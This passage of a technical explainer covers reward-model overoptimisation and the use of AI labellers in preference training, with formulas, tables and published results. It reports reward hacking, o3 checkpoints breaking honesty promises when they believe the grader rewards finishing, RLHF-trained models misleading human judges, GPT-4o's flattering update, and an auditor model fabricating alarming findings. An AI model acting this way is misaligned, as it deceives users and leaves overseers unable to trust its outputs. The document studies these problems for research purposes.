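A better algorithm cannot solve the problem in general. If low-income students valued the information at 3 instead of 10, its average value would be −0.2 and the chatbot would be right to leave it out, but the labels would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any algorithm that learns only from such comparisons will get the order of average values wrong in some cases. Asking people to rate answers on a numerical scale would provide the missing information, but it would give people with extreme preferences more influence, which can also be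 dangerous.

A proxy labeller can hide the disagreement altogether. Human labels on the grant would split 80 to 20, but a model labeller that always followed the majority view would give the same answer every time. The developer would see consistent labels and no sign that a fifth of users wanted something else.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their ideas on real labels from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each half and on both together. They measured how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick chatbots), and how well it predicted people's judgements of helpfulness.

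| Labels used for training | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model was trained on both sets without any indication of which instructions had produced each label, so it could still give a high score to a very helpful answer to a dangerous question. The same problem can arise when a developer pools labels from people and an AI model, especially if the two judge different qualities, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI.

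The team's alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single score. A wide range may mean that labellers judged the response by different standards. In one version of the method, the responses themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores with the helpfulness labels and 77% with the harmlessness labels, but only 53% with both, so the method can reveal a conflict between standards that nobody recorded. In another version, ranking responses by the bottom of their range instead of the average reduced the preference for harmful responses from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

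## What a policy does when it is optimised against proxy labels

Errors in a learned reward do damage only when a policy is trained on that reward. Training pushes the policy towards responses the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. A policy that rarely gave such responses before training may give them most of the time afterwards.

### How training amplifies an error

When training charges a policy for moving away from the reference policy, the policy that maximises the objective is

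$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

A low β makes divergence cheap, so the policy follows the reward closely.

For example, a short response A might have a true reward of 1.0 and a long response B a true reward of 0.6, but learned rewards of 1.3 and 1.5 because the labeller favoured length. If the reference policy gives each response half the time and β is 0.1, training on the learned reward makes B $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7 times, as likely as A. Training on the true reward would have made A about 55 times as likely as B. The table shows the results for other values of β.

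| β | Share of responses that are B | Average learned reward | Average true reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 55% | 1.41 | 0.78 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 1.48 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 1.50 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The developer can compute every column except the true reward, so training seems to be going well because the learned reward is rising. The true reward is falling, which makes this a case of overoptimisation. It begins at once in this example because the reward model ranks the only two responses in the wrong order. A real reward model gets many comparisons right, so training usually raises the true reward at first.

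Random errors have a milder effect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a learned reward that equals the true reward plus an independent error, where both vary according to a normal distribution. If training selects responses whose learned reward is $g$ above average, their true reward is above average by

$$g \cdot \frac{\text{Var(true reward)}}{\text{Var(true reward)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

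If the errors vary as much as the true reward does, half of the apparent gain is real. If their standard deviation is half that of the true reward, 80% is real. Under these assumptions, more optimisation always brings some real improvement, so random errors of this kind cannot explain why a policy gets worse.

For that to happen, the reward model has to make some consistent error as the policy's behaviour changes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a set of labelled answers in which the longer answer is always better. The reward model learns that length is good, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in that set, at lengths where extra words no longer help. The researchers had seen policies do this in other experiments.

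### Frozen reward models

A policy can exploit a reward model even when every label is correct. The 2017 Pong agent that learned only to avoid losing points was trained on an oracle's early labels, so labelling mistakes did not cause its behaviour.

Ibarz and colleagues tested the problem more directly by freezing the reward model from the most successful run in each of their nine Atari games and training a new agent on it from scratch. Although the new agent had a finished reward model from the start, it did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained while the reward model was still learning, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games the learned reward rose dramatically while the game's score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly rated highly.

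The new agent probably reached unlabelled situations that the first agent never encountered. If labelling continues during training, such behaviour soon turns up in the clips sent for comparison. The labeller marks it down, and the next version of the reward model stops rewarding it. Ibarz and colleagues still saw scores fall temporarily during ordinary training while the learned reward rose, especially when they had reversed some of the labels. They found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models.

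Continued labelling corrects a reward model that mispredicts what the labeller would prefer, but it does not help if the labeller prefers the wrong thing. Reward pits, where agents repeated fruitless behaviour, appeared in the same study even though people labelled new clips throughout.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Results from three Atari games don't establish a general rule for how far training can safely go. Gao and colleagues looked for one in language models. Measuring the true reward with human judges would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters, originally trained on human comparisons, as the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters and kept the rest for testing.

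They then optimised against the smaller reward models either by reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, or by best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* responses and a program returns the one with the highest learned reward. Best-of-*n* sampling doesn't change the policy itself, but the returned responses still differ from its usual ones, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for 16 responses and 5.9 for 1,000.

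Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and measure the gold reward from the reference policy's average. The results fit these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In both formulas, $a$ sets how strongly optimisation raises the gold reward, and $b$ sets how quickly errors offset that gain. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

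Both gold reward curves rise to a peak and then fall, but the learned reward does not show this fall. With best-of-*n*, the gold reward peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, for example, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 responses per prompt. With reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

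The team chose the best-of-*n* formula from experiments with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more labels both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same labels four times instead of once made no difference to the gold reward, whereas using four times as many labels improved it substantially.

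Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with six billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but the two peaked at almost the same divergence and had nearly the same gap between learned and gold reward. The experiment covered only two sizes, so it could have missed a trend.

The method of optimisation mattered much more. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-*n* to produce the same gain or the same harm, so a divergence that is safe with one method may be wasteful or dangerous with the other.

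### How far a given number of labels can take a policy

Gao and colleagues varied the number of labels but found no tidy formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. They ask how much a policy can gain from $M$ comparisons if it has a divergence budget of $K$, meaning that its KL divergence from the reference policy may not exceed $K$. In their model, the average gain in true reward is at most

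$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across possible responses, and $p$ is the share of those responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The second term in the brackets comes from the labels. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so a policy can do no better than to pick the best of those $2pM$. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$ above the mean.

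The first term comes from the divergence budget. To give only the best of many responses, a policy has to move away from the reference policy, which spreads its probability over all of them. With a budget of 2, the gain can't exceed 2σ, no matter how many labels there are.

Suppose σ is 1, $p$ is 0.01 and the budget is large enough not to matter. The last column shows the budget beyond which more divergence cannot raise the ceiling.

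| Labels | Ceiling on the gain | Largest useful budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 7.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.5 | 9.9 |

Multiplying the number of labels by a thousand raises the ceiling from 2.5 to 4.5. Cheap proxy labels can therefore bring a real gain, but one much smaller than the increase in their number. Going from 10,000 labels to a million adds 1.2 to the ceiling, and a modest bias in the labeller could easily outweigh that gain.

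The ceiling applies however the developer uses the labels, and whether the labeller is an oracle or makes mistakes according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, when there are many labels and the budget is large, a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve at least about 70% of the ceiling.

The model treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so a label on one response gives no information about a similar response that nobody compared. Real reward models, however, generalise to similar responses. The model also assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs in advance, though choosing each pair based on earlier labels might work better.

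The team tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. This model labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the labels. They then applied best-of-*n* to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each, and recorded the peak gold reward across all values of *n*. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for one based on $\log M$ and only 57% for one based on $M$.

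The experiments are therefore good evidence that returns diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The square-root version fit significantly better than the plain logarithm for the two larger reward models when the labels contained no errors. The broad pattern also held when a third of the labels were randomly changed. But the team did not train a policy by reinforcement learning. Their second method of optimisation used the $e^{r/\beta}$ formula to reweight responses that the reference policy had already generated.

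The peak was also found using the gold reward. A developer has only the learned reward, so it is easy to train past the peak.

### When the gold reward is itself a model

In both sets of experiments, the gold reward is a model's score, so the scaling laws describe how highly the labelling model rates a policy's answers, not how highly people would rate them. If the 70-billion-parameter model overrates long answers, a smaller reward model that learns to overrate them too counts as accurate, and a policy that writes longer answers appears to improve.

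Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their experiments cannot detect a second source of overoptimisation, the mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend. With a flawed labeller, performance on the intended goal may start to fall well before the gold reward peaks. A divergence budget based on their scaling laws could then be too large.

In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they trained on human labels and had people judge the results, so the pattern does not seem to be limited to model labellers. But nobody has measured the curves as carefully with people as with models, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

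### Policies that act on beliefs about the grader

The policies described so far exploit errors without any representation of a reward model. A language model may have learned that its answers are scored, and can reason about what would score well. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026). Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, while reward-seeking is reasoning about what will be rewarded and acting on it.

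Reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. A simulated boat that collects points by going round in circles is reward hacking, but it has no concept of reward. A model that decides not to fake a program's test results because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, although it behaves as intended.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader and one that follows the developer behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one kind of behaviour and the company's leaders want the opposite.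 In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. The more the two copies' behaviour differs, each towards what its grader rewards, the more the model is following the grader.

To check the method, the team trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the company's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

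They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, a model had promised to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
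| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version could therefore keep its promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The same trend appeared in harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the versions increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over those of users and the company. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between users and the company's leaders that did not involve the grader.

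Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. An open OpenAI model's behaviour shifted by 33 percentage points on average when it believed that the grader preferred something. The shift was 86 points for a version trained to exploit its tests.

These graders were automatic checks on code, so the results are only indirect evidence about reward models trained on preference labels. Højmark and colleagues caution that their findings apply to the kinds of task they tested. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to replicate the effect by applying the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. This small project used a different model, so it does not refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always make a model reward-seeking.

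*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows a calculation from population genetics to predict how a policy's behaviours change during training. Suppose a behaviour appears in a share $s$ of the policy's attempts, and those attempts earn an average advantage $A$ over the alternatives. Each training batch then increases the logarithm of the behaviour's weight in proportion to $s \times A$. If two behaviours have the same advantage, one that appears in 10% of attempts initially spreads ten times as fast as one that appears in 1%. Over 318 training runs, the report found that starting frequency and advantage together were better predictors of how behaviours changed than starting frequency alone.

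The same reasoning applies to a fault in a labeller. If the labeller favours flattery, for example, flattery will spread fastest in a policy that already flatters fairly often. Before training, a developer could measure how often the policy produces a behaviour and how strongly the labeller favours it, and look for unwanted behaviour that is both common and rewarded.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It expresses the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training as measurable quantities. The aim is to find which pressures favour misaligned traits, so that developers can change the training instead of correcting the behaviour afterwards. The team tested the framework on several training set-ups.

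*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Working out what the grader rewards can help on every task, unlike a trick that works on only one. In this model, even a very rare tendency to reason about reward comes to dominate if the tasks are varied enough. This result remains a hypothesis about real training.

Developers normally respond to exploitation by adding training examples on which the unwanted strategy fails. If the hypothesis is right, this remedy has a drawback, because a policy that correctly predicts each grader's preferences earns a high reward on those examples too. Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may only teach the model what is rewarded in a particular setting. With a proxy labeller, a reward-seeking policy could produce what the labeller prefers even where the policy can predict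 that people would want something else.

### Human approval can be exploited too

None of this is unique to proxy labellers. In early work at OpenAI, a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback to grasp a ball instead learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. Gao and colleagues cite this as a case of labellers choosing something that merely looks like what they want.

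In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a long text, or its solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks. The rate at which people mistook wrong answers for right ones rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

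A good set of automatic tests would reject a faulty program however convincing it looked. A proxy labeller can therefore be the safer choice if it can check something that people can't. Some model labellers lack this advantage because, like people, they give higher scores to confident or lengthy answers.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

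These ratings came from the people the system was meant to serve, but users can approve of an answer in the moment without being well served by it. Before the release, small trials had also suggested that users liked the new version, but these tested for the same kind of approval that had shaped the training and did not reveal the problem. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable measurements.

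### Ensembles

One way to limit exploitation is to train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same labels, each with a different random start and order of examples. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The penalty was the variance of the scores times a constant, for which 0.5 worked best.

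Suppose four reward models score response B at 1.0 and the fifth mistakenly scores it at 3.5, while all five roughly agree on response A.

| Rule | A (1.3, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.5) | B (1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Lowest score | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Average minus half the variance | 1.4 | 1.0 |

A policy trained on the average would learn to prefer B. The other two rules favour A.

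The experiments followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a seven-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences as the gold reward. In some runs, Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-*n*, ensembles raised the final gold reward over that of single reward models by up to about 30% with correct labels and up to about 75% with a quarter reversed. The lowest-score and variance rules showed no overoptimisation at up to 12,500 responses per prompt, but using the plain average still led to overoptimisation when labels were reversed.

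In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules alone reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Combining them with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) stopped it without noticeably reducing the gold reward.

These gains are large, but the reversed labels were random, and ensembles handle random errors best. If all five models had learned a labeller's preference for length, each would have scored the long response in the earlier example at about 1.5 and the short one at about 1.3, so no rule for combining the scores would favour the short response.

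### Limits on divergence

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not correct its direction. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold reward at any given divergence did not measurably improve. The penalty ended progress earlier, much as stopping training would have. They warn that this result may depend on the training algorithm's settings.

Coste and colleagues found similar results. With a single reward model and a quarter of the labels reversed, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, 20 times the weight that sufficed with an ensemble. At that weight, the policy also lost a good part of the improvement it could have made.

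A tight limit is still useful when nobody knows where the gold reward peaks. In the example of the short and long responses, raising β from 0.1 to 1 cuts the loss of true reward from 0.15 to 0.02. But if the learned reward had been right, the same limit would have prevented most of the gain. A developer who doubts the labels has to choose a limit without knowing whether the learned reward is right, unless somebody checks the policy's responses against a more trustworthy standard.

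### Fresh labels during training

Collecting new labels as the policy changes deals with a different weakness, the reward model's ignorance of behaviour that nobody has labelled yet. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit for reinforcement learning. Suppose that training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round. If every reward model is as good as the first and the distances simply add up, the final gold reward is

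$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b \log k)$$

At the distance where a single round would peak, this multiplies the gain by $1 + \log k$, which is 1.7 for two rounds and 2.4 for four. The team did not test the prediction and expects it to fail when the rounds are very short. The extra gain comes only from the part of the formula that contains $b$, and new rounds don't recover the part of the learned reward that was random error from the start.

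One practical advantage of proxy labellers is that a model can judge new responses within seconds, before further training changes the policy. Labels collected throughout training from a moderately faulty AI labeller could therefore lead to a better policy than human labels collected once at the beginning. No published experiment seems to compare the two at equal cost.

Some methods update the reward model without new labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activity as well as the text of each response. After each training step, the method takes the reward model's highest- and lowest-scored responses to each prompt, treats them as a labelled pair, and retrains a small part of the reward model on these pairs. Compared with the same training algorithm with an ordinary reward model, this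 raised win rates by 5.2% to 8.0% on a test of general instructions and by 6.3% on summaries.

The pairs are pseudo-labels, so the method may help the reward model keep up with the policy's changing style, but it can also reinforce the reward model's mistakes.

### Changing what the labeller judges

How a labeller judges can matter as much as how often it judges. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, an Anthropic project, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded each investigation separately. One reward scored how concerning the findings were, and the other depended on whether the auditor had found a behaviour that the team had planted. The auditor exploited both rewards by learning to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established.

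The team then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same situation. This was harder to exploit, perhaps because an exaggerated report looks weaker beside a sound one. But when every model in training had a planted behaviour, training gave the auditor no incentive to report that a model was harmless, so the team had to include models without one to keep false alarms rare. When these made up half of the training, the auditor matched a much larger Anthropic model on the team's overall measure of audit quality.

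## Correcting many proxy labels with a few human ones

A developer who has both human and AI labels could train on all of them. Lee and colleagues tried this in their summary experiment. They trained one reward model on both kinds of label and another on the human labels alone, then trained a policy with each. Raters preferred the policy trained with both kinds of label to the reference policy 71% of the time, and the human-only policy 74% of the time, a difference that was not significant. Raters also had no preference between the two policies when they compared them directly. The researchers had tens of thousands of human labels, so the AI labels may have added little. They thought other ways of combining the two kinds might work better.

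When human labels are scarce, mixing fails for a different reason: there are too few of them to offset the AI's bias. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a good short answer, A, and a weaker long answer, B, people are unbiased and prefer A 60% of the time, while an AI labeller favours length and prefers A 45% of the time. If a developer pools 200 human labels with 10,000 AI labels, 45.3% of the pooled labels favour A, and the reward model still ranks B first. Human labels would have to make up more than a third of the pool for it to rank A first. Xia and colleagues warn that mixing may even reinforce the AI's biases.

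The 200 human labels can do much more if the developer uses them to measure how far the AI labels are off.

### Measuring the error and subtracting it

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would prefer a new policy's responses to an old one's. An AI model labels 10,000 pairs, and the new policy wins 62% of them. The developer then draws another 200 pairs at random from the same source and has both the AI and people label them. On these pairs, the new policy wins 60% by the AI's labels and 54% by the human labels. The AI's labels therefore overstate the win rate by about 6 points, and subtracting those from 62% gives a corrected win rate of 56%.

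Write $\bar A$ for the AI's average and $\bar H$ for the human one. The estimate is

$$\hat P = \bar A_{\text{all}} - \big(\bar A_{\text{shared}} - \bar H_{\text{shared}}\big)$$

The AI's average is added once and subtracted once, so its bias cancels, however large. If the shared pairs are a random sample, only chance error remains.

Xia and colleagues trace this idea to survey statistics in the 1970s. Machine-learning researchers have called it prediction-powered inference since 2023. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing literature that uses it to evaluate AI systems with cheap model judges and a little human feedback.

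### How much the AI labels add

Removing the bias does not make the estimate precise. With $n$ shared pairs and $N$ pairs that only the AI has labelled, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(A - H)}{n} + \frac{\text{Var}(A)}{N}}$$

For a single pair, $A - H$ is 0 if the AI and the person agree and 1 or −1 if they don't. Its variance is therefore close to the share of pairs on which they disagree. If that share is 25%, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.035. The 200 human labels alone would give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.54 \times 0.46 / 200}$, which is also 0.035, so the 10,000 AI labels don't make the estimate more precise.

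The remedy is to give the AI labels less weight:

$$\hat P_\lambda = \bar H_{\text{shared}} + \lambda\big(\bar A_{\text{all}} - \bar A_{\text{shared}}\big)$$

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction and an answer of 56%, while setting it to 0 ignores the AI's labels and gives 54%. The best λ depends on how closely the AI's labels follow people's, which the developer can estimate from the shared pairs. The table shows the results for the example.

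| Pairs on which AI and people disagree | Standard error, human labels alone | Standard error, plain correction | Best λ | Standard error, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.035 | 0.022 | 0.80 | 0.021 |
| 25% | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.49 | 0.031 |
| 32% | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.35 | 0.033 |

The last row is realistic. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of the comparisons in a human-labelled dataset. At that rate, applying the plain correction would give a less precise estimate than discarding the AI labels.

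In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) prove that a weighting of this kind gives an estimate at least as precise as one from the true labels alone, even if the models behind it predict badly. The proof applies to large samples. With 200 shared pairs, the developer can estimate λ only roughly, and a poor estimate of λ may reduce precision slightly.

A better AI labeller would help far more than additional labels from the same one. At 25% disagreement and the best λ, the 200 human labels are worth about 260. An unlimited supply of AI labels would raise that to only about 265, because most of the remaining error comes from the small shared sample. Cutting disagreement to 10% would make the 200 labels worth about 540.

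Another option is to use AI labels only where they are likely to be right. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* trained classifiers to predict from the prompt and the two responses whether GPT-5.2's choice would match the human one, then used the predictions to filter the AI labels. Filtering is safe only if the final estimate still represents the pairs whose AI labels were removed.

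### From one number to a policy

A win rate is a single number, but a policy has to learn which responses are better on many kinds of prompt. An AI labeller might overstate the new policy's win rate by 10 points on conversation and understate it by 10 points on mathematics. If the two kinds of prompt were equally common, the average error would be zero, and subtracting it would leave both errors in place. Xia and colleagues therefore apply the correction to the training loss, where each pair contributes separately.

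Their main method, debiased DPO (DB-DPO), builds on DPO, which uses the earlier formula for the best policy in reverse. It works back from how much training has changed a response's probability to the reward that the policy implies. Write $q_1$ and $q_2$ for the factors by which training has multiplied the probabilities of two responses to the same prompt, compared with the reference policy. The implied reward gap between them is

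$$u = \beta \log \frac{q_1}{q_2}$$

DPO puts this gap into the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss for one pair is $\log(1 + e^{-u})$ if the label favours the first response and $\log(1 + e^{u})$ if it favours the second. For example, if β is 0.1 and training has doubled the first response's probability and halved the second's, $u$ is $0.1 \times \log 4$, or 0.14. The loss is 0.63 if the label favours the first response and 0.76 if it favours the second.

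DB-DPO also has the AI label the pairs that people have labelled. Write $\ell(A)$ for the DPO loss with the AI's label and $\ell(H)$ for the loss with the human one. The corrected loss is

$$\text{loss} = \underset{\text{AI-labelled pairs}}{\text{average}}\ \ell(A) \;-\; \underset{\text{human-labelled pairs}}{\text{average}}\ w\,\big[\ell(A) - \ell(H)\big]$$

This has the same form as the corrected win rate. The second term, the residual, is the part of the loss that comes from differences between the AI's labels and people's. The weight $w$ is explained below.

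If the AI and the person agree on a pair, the bracket is zero. If they disagree, it equals the implied reward gap in favour of the person's choice, so lowering the loss raises that choice's reward. In the example of the short and long answers, AI labels alone would train the policy to imply a 45% chance that A is preferred. With enough human labels, the residual subtracts 0.15 × $u$, and the total equals the DPO loss for labels that favour A 60% of the time.

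The same algebra creates a risk when there are few human labels. The ordinary DPO loss flattens out as the policy agrees more strongly with a label, but the residual keeps falling at a constant rate. A flexible policy could therefore lower the loss without limit by moving further and further towards the human choice on the few pairs where people overruled the AI. The theory behind DB-DPO excludes this by assuming that rewards are bounded. In the experiments, each policy trained on the data only once, so it probably had little opportunity to move that far.

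### Weighting pairs from another source

The human-labelled pairs often come from an older public dataset, while the AI-labelled pairs come from the model that is about to be trained. The AI's average error may differ between the two. DB-DPO therefore weights each human-labelled pair by how much more likely its responses are in the AI-labelled data:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{AI data}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{human data}}(y_1 \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{AI data}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{human data}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

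If one response is three times as likely in the AI-labelled data and the other twice as likely, the pair counts six times. These probabilities are usually unknown, so Xia and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which source a response came from and calculated the weights from its predictions. They split the data in half and used a classifier trained on one half to weight the other.

Large weights make the result depend on a handful of pairs, so the team limited them to between 0.8 and 1.25. A pair that should have a weight of 6 therefore gets 1.25, before a final rescaling. This limit may be why the weights made little difference. On summaries, they raised DB-DPO's win rate from 74.0% to 74.6% with one AI judge and from 73.6% to 74.1% with another, and both gains are within the margin of error.

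The method comes with a mathematical guarantee, which rests on several assumptions:

- People choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and the policy is flexible enough to represent their true reward.
- Prompts in the two datasets come from the same distribution.
- The source of the human-labelled pairs could have produced any response that appears in the AI-labelled data, and extreme weights are rare.

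Under these and some technical conditions, the policy's shortfall in reward has three parts. The first shrinks as AI labels accumulate. The second depends on the disagreement rate divided by the number of human labels, so halving the disagreement rate reduces it as much as doubling the number of human labels. The third comes from errors in the weights, and more human labels do not remove it.

The guarantee shows how the shortfall changes but gives little information about its size. This is because the whole bound is divided by the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any response, and that probability is tiny for a long text.

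### Tests with models in place of people

Xia and colleagues tested DB-DPO on film reviews that should sound positive, on summaries and on single-turn conversations. They gave each AI labeller a deliberate fault. The review labeller favoured whichever review came first when the two were close, the summary labeller favoured longer summaries, and the conversation labeller favoured responses it would have been likely to write itself. The labellers agreed with the target labels on 63% to 67% of pairs.

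Models supplied all the target labels in these experiments. A stronger sentiment model labelled the reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, stood in for people on the other tasks. In the main experiments, the developer had target labels for 20% of the data. The table gives win rates against the untrained model's reviews, the dataset's own summaries and the dataset's preferred replies.

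| Task and judge | DPO on mixed labels | DB-DPO | DPO on target labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, sentiment model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Conversations, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Conversations, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

The last column shows what a full set of target labels would achieve. DB-DPO closed between 29% and 55% of the gap. On summaries, with Haiku as the judge, it did slightly better with 10% target labels (73.4%) than mixing did with 30% (72.5%). The two were about equal when judged by GPT-6 Luna, which was not used in training. The correction therefore helped roughly as much as tripling the number of target labels. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, and the differences on conversations are small enough to be due to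 chance.

The comparison lacks a baseline policy trained on the 20% of target labels alone. The AI labellers disagreed with the target labels on 33% to 37% of pairs. In the win-rate example, a plain correction does worse than human labels alone at such rates, and DB-DPO has no weight like λ to prevent this. The AI labels may still have helped, since training a policy is a different problem from estimating a win rate, but these results show only that correcting them is better than mixing them in uncorrected.

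A second method in the same study, DIPO, doesn't use the Bradley–Terry formula. It directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's responses to the reference policy's, and corrects that estimate during training. Its results were less consistent. On summaries with 30% target labels, its win rate with GPT-6 Luna as the judge was 63.5%, compared with 68.8% for the uncorrected version.

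Adding a term based only on the target labels (DIPO+) raised the win rates in all the main tests. But the extra term also halves the effective penalty for moving away from the reference policy, as Xia and colleagues point out, so part of the gain may come from the weaker penalty.

### Sending doubtful pairs to people

If people check a random sample of the AI's labels, most of the labels they check will already be correct. A developer who wants clean training labels, rather than an estimate of the AI's average error, could have people check only the labels that are probably wrong.

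Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, found such labels with a reward model. They had GPT-4o label every pair and trained the reward model on its labels. A reward model learns the patterns that most labels share, so it tends to contradict the labels that don't fit. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. A program ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports GPT-4o's choice.
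2. Where the reward model contradicts GPT-4o most strongly, the program reverses the label without asking anybody.
3. People label the next most doubtful pairs.
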